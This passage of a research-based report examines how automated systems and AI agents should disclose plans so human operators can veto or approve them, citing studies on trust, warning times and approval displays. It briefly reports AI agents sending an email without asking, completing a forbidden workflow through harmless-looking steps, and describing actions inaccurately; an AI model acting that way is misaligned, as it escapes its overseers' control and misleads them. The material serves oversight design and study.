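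| Outcome, compared with standard training | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better (p = 0.024) | No clear difference |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better (p = 0.007) | No clear difference (p = 0.173) |
| Information offered per request | Higher (p = 0.030) | No clear difference (p = 0.517) |
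| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the fifth mission | No clear difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) |

Coordination training helped teams overcome the pilot's failures, but it did not raise their trust. Calibration training raised trust but did not help them overcome failures, so a designer who looked only at the trust ratings would have chosen the wrong training.

It's also unclear whether calibration training made trust better calibrated, because the pilot had the same scripted failures in every group and the experiment had no standard for how much trust the pilot deserved. The training was meant to lower people's initial expectations, but the paper reports a difference between the groups only after the fifth mission. Perhaps the warning just made later failures less disappointing. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, goodwill and integrity showed no significant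 difference between the groups.

The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, such as a blank screen, and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. But coordination training helped with the pilot's failures. They suggest this was because it got teams used to sending information promptly. They also point out that participants had no alternative to relying on the pilot, so knowing how far to trust it may have been of little use. That knowledge could be more useful to an operator who has a stop button.

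### Cadets who judge AI better

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes a prediction that cadets might trust AI too much, because military training encourages people to rely on decision-support systems. It also describes the opposite prediction, that cadets might be better at judging AI because West Point teaches them about it.

The results favoured the second prediction. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports a comparison of 236 cadets with 702 demographically similar members of the public. Cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken AI, scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, and more often took account of the AI's own confidence indicators. About twice as many cadets as members of the public worried about dangerous consequences, but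 cadets were also more likely to call AI exciting (79.5% compared with 61.6%), so they weren't just more suspicious of the technology.

The researchers compared two existing groups, so the study did not test the effect of training, despite the article's headline. West Point selects its students, so the cadets might have done better even without its courses. A stronger test would assign some cadets to a course at random and compare them with the rest. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. The AI in the study gave advice rather than announcing actions of its own.

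### Signallers who predict the next route

Balfe and colleagues studied railway signallers who work with Automated Route Setting, a system that sets train routes on parts of the British network and decides which train goes first when some are late. The system doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to predict it. If they disagree with the route they expect, they can block the system on one section of track or set a route before it does.

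The researchers watched 21 signallers at work in four control centres, each for 90 minutes, and recorded their activity every five seconds. All had used the system for at least five years. On average, they spent 48% of their time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19% and varied widely even between people who worked at the same desk with nearly identical traffic.

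Signallers who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted the system and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They were also more likely to agree that it "gives explicit information on its intended actions" (p < 0.05), although everyone used the same system and it announced no routes. Perhaps they knew it well enough to infer the next route from the timetable and the trains' positions, or perhaps people who like a system tend to agree with any favourable statement about it. Researchers therefore can't rely on such answers to establish what a system displays.

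These differences are tentative. The researchers compared the eight signallers who intervened least with the five who intervened most. The questionnaire had 19 statements, and they compared groups on three activities. If they tested every statement for each activity, they ran 57 tests and about three would be significant by chance, compared with the nine that were. They also didn't record which interventions were necessary, so the study can't show whether the signallers who trusted the system more were better or worse at oversight.

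Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more for trust in real safety-critical systems than reliability or competence, which matter most in laboratory studies. But laboratory studies can vary how reliable a system is, while these signallers all used the same system, so its actual reliability could hardly explain why some trusted it more than others. Both findings could be right if reliability largely determines average trust in a system and understanding explains why some people trust it more than their colleagues do.

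The signallers' trust was specific, as Lee and See recommend. They agreed that the system worked well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. Most considered it less competent than themselves, but they rarely switched it off. They usually overrode individual decisions instead.

### F-16 pilots and the chevrons

F-16 fighter jets announce one automatic action. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and then hands control back. As the danger grows, two arrow-shaped symbols called chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display to show when the system is about to act. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the designers set it to act when the pilot has between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left to react. That is too late for a written warning, but a pilot can watch the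 chevrons close in.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 experimental test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system, but they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because it had performed reliably in tests and because the recovery, a steep pull-up with the wings level, matched how they had learned to fly.

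Test pilots are unusual, so the later research on operational pilots is more informative. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a set of slides from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises three years of surveys and interviews. The activation rate in the table is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
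|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

Pilots liked the chevrons from the first year and said they made the system predictable, but that was not enough to produce high trust. Trust was moderate at best at that stage, when pilots knew little about the system and it had made many early errors. It grew as they gained experience and heard about colleagues whose lives the system had saved. A video of one student pilot's rescue became "kind of legendary". Engineers also used the researchers' findings to improve the system. Because all the pilots had chevrons, the surveys can't show how much the symbols contributed to trust.

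Errors did not permanently destroy trust either. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites a pilot who thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Some units did fly with the system off in the first year, but trust still rose. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots had a healthy scepticism and attributed faults to hardware problems. Blaming the hardware may have let them keep trusting the system's decisions.

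The chevrons also had a use their designers may not have intended. Because they show how close the aircraft is to needing a rescue, Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots could use them to take greater risks. Ho and colleagues likewise found that the cue could change how pilots flew on operations. By the third year, according to Lyons, the chevrons had become part of training and operations for strafing, or firing at ground targets from a low-flying aircraft. This shows that experienced users can turn an announcement into a tool for something else, though it doesn't prove that pilots took more risks, since the chevrons may have made an already dangerous task safer. A drone operator who learns how close to a cable the drone will stop might likewise start flying up to that limit.

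### Knowing what a good plan looks like

Experts can compare an announced plan with what they would have done themselves. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), working controllers commented aloud while watching two programs direct simulated aircraft. One program, Hawk, highlighted the other aircraft that affected its decision but planned only its next instruction. The other, Falcon, also displayed complete plans for every aircraft involved.

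The controllers found faults that a novice would probably have missed. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers said the faster one was catching up at only 12 knots, which was "basically nothing". They also couldn't understand why Hawk kept steering another aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. They valued Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret", so even experts can struggle when a system discloses a detailed plan.

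The controllers' trust fell when a program repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues note that a program can be transparent and safe but still lose controllers' trust if it falls short of their professional standards. Judging a program by those standards is useful when they reflect real risks or inefficiencies, but it could also lead experts to reject a sound plan because no human controller would have chosen it. The findings are preliminary, and the controllers were watching so that they could comment, so they were probably more attentive than on an ordinary shift.

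Experience may also help people avoid judging a whole system by its worst part. Distrust of one drone can spread to the rest, but *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes research in which experienced fighter pilots could distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones.

### Habits formed on reliable systems

Experience can also teach people that checking is seldom necessary. Signallers who spent the most time on other things were more confident that the route-setting system was right when they were unsure about its decision (p < 0.05). Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes research in which flight crews given wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with only a paper checklist, and talked less before deciding. Olson and Sarter's airline pilots also missed many conflicts, and some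 experienced software developers skip reading the code when the plan looks good. None of these studies compared experts with beginners, so they show that experts make such mistakes but not that experience causes them.

*Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) reports that experienced airline pilots also learn to guard against complacency. The signallers never left their desks for more than three minutes. They often intervened after a period of sitting back and watching, so a relaxed posture didn't mean they had stopped paying attention. They seemed to watch closely when they expected to have to act and save effort at other times. This works well if problems arise where they expect them, but it protects less well against surprises.

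A hypothetical example shows how the two effects could cancel out. Suppose an inspection drone announces each turn to its operator:

| Operator | Bad turns watched | Recognised as bad | Stopped in time | All bad turns stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% |
| Experienced | 40% | 90% | 100% | 36% |

The two operators stop the same share of bad turns but need different help. The trainee needs to learn what a dangerous turn looks like, while the experienced operator mostly needs a reason to check for one. Showing the experienced operator more pictures of cables would do little.

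*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) suggests that air traffic controllers who may one day supervise such programs should rotate roles, continue to control traffic by hand, and be trained in the programs' methods and limits. Working by hand should preserve their ability to recognise a bad plan, but it won't necessarily make them check the plans when a program is controlling traffic.

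Practice with planted errors could address both problems, provided instructors know where the errors are. The US Navy has been developing simulated crewmates for trainees on its patrol aircraft. Anania, Killilea and Atkinson (2018), in *The Application of Automation Systems for Training*, warn that when a trainee gets something wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the error came from the trainee, the automation, or the trainee's misunderstanding of the automation. An instructor who had planted a bad turn in the drone's plan could rule out an unexpected software fault and check whether the trainee looked at the camera picture before letting the drone proceed.

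## How should a system disclose its plan so that people can intervene?

A system should announce an action early enough for a person to stop it, and interrupt that person only when their answer could change what happens. It should wait for approval before taking an irreversible action, and announce any change of plan that might alter the person's decision. These steps all take time or attention, so designers have to choose when to use them.

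### How much warning does a veto need?

A veto works only if the warning lasts longer than the person takes to respond:

lead time > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Suppose the drone's operator needs two seconds to notice a message, six to find the planned path in the camera picture and spot the cable, three to decide, and one to press "stop". That adds up to 12 seconds, so a ten-second warning would be too short even if the operator did everything right. If the drone then takes two seconds to halt, the warning has to last at least 14 seconds.

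The FAA's *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), a guide from the US aviation regulator, estimates that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to avoid another aircraft. Seeing and recognising the aircraft takes 1.1 seconds, realising that it is on a collision course takes 5, and choosing which way to turn takes 4. Moving the controls takes another 0.4 seconds, and the pilot's aircraft takes 2 to respond. Because most of the time is spent understanding the danger and deciding what to do, a clearer picture of the danger could save more time than a louder alarm would.

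Drivers can respond much faster. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control. But the studies timed drivers only until they first braked, steered or pressed a button, which doesn't show that they understood the situation. Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer than those who weren't. In a few studies, people responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, so the drone's tablet should probably make a sound when it shows an alert.

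Designers who base the length of a warning on the average response time can give operators too little warning. If an operator's response times follow a bell curve with a mean of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 3, a 12-second warning is too short half of the time. Covering 95% of responses takes about 17 seconds, or 19 if the system needs two more seconds to halt. Real response times usually include more very slow ones than a bell curve would, so even 19 seconds may not be enough.

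Decisions about AI agents can take longer still. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. Even with the simplest prompt, half of the decisions took more than 16 seconds, so a ten-second veto window would have closed before at least half of them were made. People might have decided faster under that limit, since Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster when they have less time.

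To give a longer warning, a system has to move more slowly or announce plans it is less certain to follow. Suppose a drone plans each turn from what its camera can see 50 metres ahead. At five metres a second, it can give at most ten seconds' warning, and it would have to slow to 2.5 metres a second to give twenty. It could instead use a map to announce turns earlier, but then it would change its plan more often and the operator would have to read more messages.

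### How many announcements can one operator review?

An operator who supervises several drones can run out of time even if every warning is long enough:

share of time spent reviewing = drones × announcements per drone per hour × seconds per review / 3,600

If each drone makes 30 announcements an hour and the operator takes 12 seconds to review each one, reviewing announcements from four drones takes 1,440 seconds, or 40% of the hour. With ten drones, it would take the whole hour.

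Announcements can overlap even if the operator is busy only 40% of the time. If they arrive at random and the operator handles them in order, about two in five will arrive while the operator is still handling an earlier one. The operator will get to those ten seconds after they arrive, on average, so they need about 22 seconds of warning instead of 12.

One remedy is batching, in which the operator reviews several steps together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists approval of a whole plan, as in the coding agent Devin, among the ways to reduce fatigue. But batching may save less time than it seems. If the drone groups five turns into one message, the operator spends 3 seconds noticing the message and pressing a button, but still needs 9 seconds to understand and judge each turn. The batch takes 48 seconds instead of 60, and the operator's workload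 falls from 40% of the hour to 32%. The operator also has to judge the later turns before the drone's camera can show what is there.

Asking about only some actions saves the operator more work. If the drone asks about ten of its 30 hourly actions, the workload falls to about 13%. But the operator never sees a bad action that the drone fails to select. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that checked an agent's actions against the user's instructions, and it detected 89% of violations. In their separate experiment, volunteers using the best display refused 76% of unsafe actions. At those rates, the program and the person together would stop about 68% of bad actions.

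*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding where in a long task an AI agent should pause for a check. Its model compares the time a check takes with the time people would otherwise spend finding an error and having the agent redo the work. It schedules more checks where errors are likely. In one example, the first two steps each had a 70% chance of success and the next three each had an 85% to 90% chance. Starting from the end of the first step, the model placed checks after the second, third and fifth steps.

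Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that made mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks. But the model minimises the user's time on the assumption that the agent can redo a failed step, which a drone can't do after turning into a cable. The model also assumes that people who check will find the error, yet in an earlier study by the same team they missed it in 5 of 40 trials.

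Another option is to let people choose what the system asks about. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

| Who chose what to ask about | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
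|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the agent asked about everything) | 18.0 | 60% |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

Users could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on everything. Yan doesn't establish why, but people may have felt that their rules had already protected them. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

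The AI model's selection led to nearly half as many requests and only slightly less protection. However, it had picked out all seven unrequested actions, and a real system might miss some.

### Inform, veto or consent?

An operator with a veto must decide when to step in, which is difficult even for experts. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) studied a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. They asked four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work together on a problem in which an aircraft had lost its radio and altitude reporting where two streams of traffic crossed, just after it started to climb.

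One controller wanted to take command of all the incoming aircraft, but another warned of "a mad scramble". Taking command of only the nearest aircraft would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled traffic. Someone else proposed that every aircraft announce its manoeuvres before making them, but a controller replied that they "couldn't care less" in the middle of an emergency. The controllers eventually left the problem to the pilots.

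Dekker and Woods describe this as a double bind. Controllers who step in early have little evidence that they need to, and must restrict many aircraft because they don't yet know which are in danger. If they wait for evidence, they may have no time left to act on it. Experience may not solve the problem, because controllers who step in early never find out whether they needed to. The study was small and exploratory. It also had no time limit, so the choice would probably be harder in practice.

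An alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold has the same problem, since it will often come too early or too late. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine instead show when it is having more and more difficulty. The drone could display how hard it is working to hold its course in the wind, so the operator could start watching before anything went wrong. The display could be a small gauge instead of an alert, to avoid adding to the flood of messages.

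Consent removes part of the double bind, because the system stops at a known point and waits. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 people supervised four simulated drones that labelled targets as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the consent condition, people confirmed each label. In another, the drones entered the labels and people could change them afterwards. Rebensky and colleagues call this "veto", but it is closer to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system acts and then informs people.

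People identified 89.1% of targets correctly with consent and 88.5% without, and their workload was also nearly the same. But they left more of the drones' labelling mistakes uncorrected when they didn't have to confirm each label. This finding is tentative because each five-minute mission contained only two such mistakes.

People also want a system to ask for consent before some actions much more than before others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview.

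| Task | Trust (1 to 5) | Wanted the agent to ask first (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Write and send an email | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Compare internships | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files before submitting an assignment | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email but still expected it to pause first. Pochampally and colleagues suggest the students objected because the email reached another person and they could not take it back. Checking an assignment had higher stakes, but the agent only gave advice, which the students could verify before submitting their work.

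The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways too. Students also rated the email as the least successful task, which may explain some of the drop in trust. The study shows that people wanted a preview, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake in one.

There is still a good reason to keep approval for irreversible actions. If the operator doesn't respond, the expected loss under veto is the chance that the action is bad multiplied by the damage. Under consent, it is the cost of waiting. Suppose 1% of actions are bad and a minute of hovering costs $2:

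- A collision costs $5,000, so going ahead with a turn near the mast has an expected loss of $50. The drone should wait.
- A blurred photograph costs $20 to retake, so going ahead has an expected loss of 20 cents. The drone should take the picture.

If people can easily undo an action, stopping it late does little harm, so informing them may be enough. Requiring consent is also a poor choice when waiting is dangerous, as with the F-16's collision avoidance system, which can't wait for a pilot to approve a pull-up.

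Approval also loses value if the system asks for it too often. In Du and colleagues' driving simulator, where every proposal was sensible, asking for approval did not raise trust ratings. In Anthropic's coding study, people caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the agent's requests gave too little information. For example, a request might show the command to run a script but not what the script would do.

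Part of the problem is that "approve" is nearly always the right answer. Suppose 10 of the drone's 1,000 turns are bad, and 8 of those are among the 80 turns near cables. If the drone requests approval for every turn, the operator should refuse one request in 100. If it requests approval only near cables, they should refuse one in ten, which gives them much more reason to check each request. Two bad turns would still go ahead without a request, so the drone should also announce its turns away from cables and let the operator veto them.

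The system also shouldn't treat a run of approvals as permission to stop asking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference. They also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. A drone operator who rejects a left turn may want the drone to try again a metre further out or to avoid the left side altogether, and a single "stop" button doesn't let the operator indicate which.

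### When should a changed plan trigger a new announcement?

A system should make a new announcement when a change could alter the person's decision. The drone's operator needs to know if the drone will pass on the other side of the mast, photograph a different antenna, skip or add a step, or fly closer to an obstacle than announced, but not if a gust moved its path by 20 centimetres. No experiment discussed here tested where to set this threshold, so designers would have to find it by trial.

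The drone should compare each new path with the last one the operator saw, not with the version just before it. Otherwise, it could move its path half a metre closer to the mast five times, each change too small to announce, and end up 2.5 metres off the path the operator approved.

AI agents can also do something forbidden through a series of steps that look harmless. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a request that describes only the last step doesn't reveal the problem. Their design shows the user's original instruction beside the request and states where the file's contents came from.

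An approval should cover only the action the person saw. In Hossain and colleagues' design, the system checks again if the details change after the review. It also takes those details from a record of what the agent does, not from the agent's own description. A mismatch between the two was the most common error in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study. For example, an agent's list of actions included "click July 4th" but the screen showed 9 July.

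A significant change to the drone's plan should cancel any earlier approval and restart the veto countdown. If the drone has to swerve at once, it should do so, then hover and report what it did. The message should include the reason for a change, but the operator should still get a chance to object, since people in Kox and colleagues' experiment kept trusting a robot whose explanation turned out to be wrong.

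### A sample disclosure for the drone

The next table applies these choices to one inspection. The drone draws its planned path over the camera image whenever it announces a turn and beeps when it needs an answer.

| Moment | What the tablet shows | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | "Take three photographs of the upper antenna. Route: left around the mast, up to the antenna, back to the field. Stay below 60 metres." Buttons: "start", "change" | The drone stays on the ground |
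| Turn in open air | "Turning left in 20 seconds." Button: "stop" | The drone turns |
| Turn near the mast | "Waiting to turn left around the mast. Thin cables may not show up in this light. Check the left of the picture." Buttons: "go", "try another path", "keep off this side" | The drone hovers, then returns to the field if its battery runs low |
| Photographs | A line in the flight log | The drone takes them |
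| Changed plan | "New plan: turn right, not left. Cable found on the left. Your earlier approval no longer applies." Buttons: "go", "stop" | The drone hovers |
| Emergency | "Swerved right to avoid a cable. Now hovering." Buttons: "continue", "return" | The drone hovers, then returns to the field if its battery runs low |

The messages are short because the operator has to read them while looking at the picture. The first lists all the steps so that the operator can notice a missing photograph, much as Waypoint lists the tests that finished software should pass. A drone that goes home automatically could hit the same cable, so the operator should approve a safe return route before take-off.

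### Planting flawed plans to test the design

To test whether this disclosure works, designers need to give operators some flawed plans and count how many they stop. Asking operators whether they feel in control is not enough, because people in Yan's experiment reported a high sense of control with all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, each volunteer used one of four displays to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. The sensitivity figures in the table come from applying the signal detection formula to each group's totals.

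| What the display showed | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | Sensitivity (d') | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 1.26 | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.45 | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 1.60 | 38.6 seconds |
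| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 1.77 | 33.2 seconds |

People with fuller displays refused more actions, both safe and unsafe, but they also became better at telling the two apart. Fuller displays took more time, and even the better of the two fullest took twice as long as the simplest. The last display led to an estimated 8 or so percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the data were also compatible with no difference.

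A test for the drone could use the same measures with far fewer flaws, because people who expect every second plan to be bad will be unusually alert. Thirty operators could each review 100 plans, five of them flawed, with the new disclosure, and another thirty could do the same with the current one. The flaws should include wrong targets, dangerous paths, missing steps, and added steps. Each design would then get 150 reviews of flawed plans. If the decisions were independent, that would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of flawed plans stopped. Because each operator makes several of these decisions, the designers should recruit more than thirty operators per design.

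Researchers should count a flawed plan as stopped only if the operator acts before the drone would have done harm. They should also record needless stops, where operators look, and how operators rate their trust in the drone. A third group with no announcements would show whether announcements help. In a few extra flights, the drone should announce a safe turn and then start a different one, to test whether operators notice the change.

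The test should continue for several weeks, because operators who check carefully on the first day may be pressing "go" out of habit by the twentieth. A simulator is the safest place for it. If designers also plant flaws in real flights, the drone must not carry out any planted turn the operator misses, and the operator should learn about the mistake straight afterwards.
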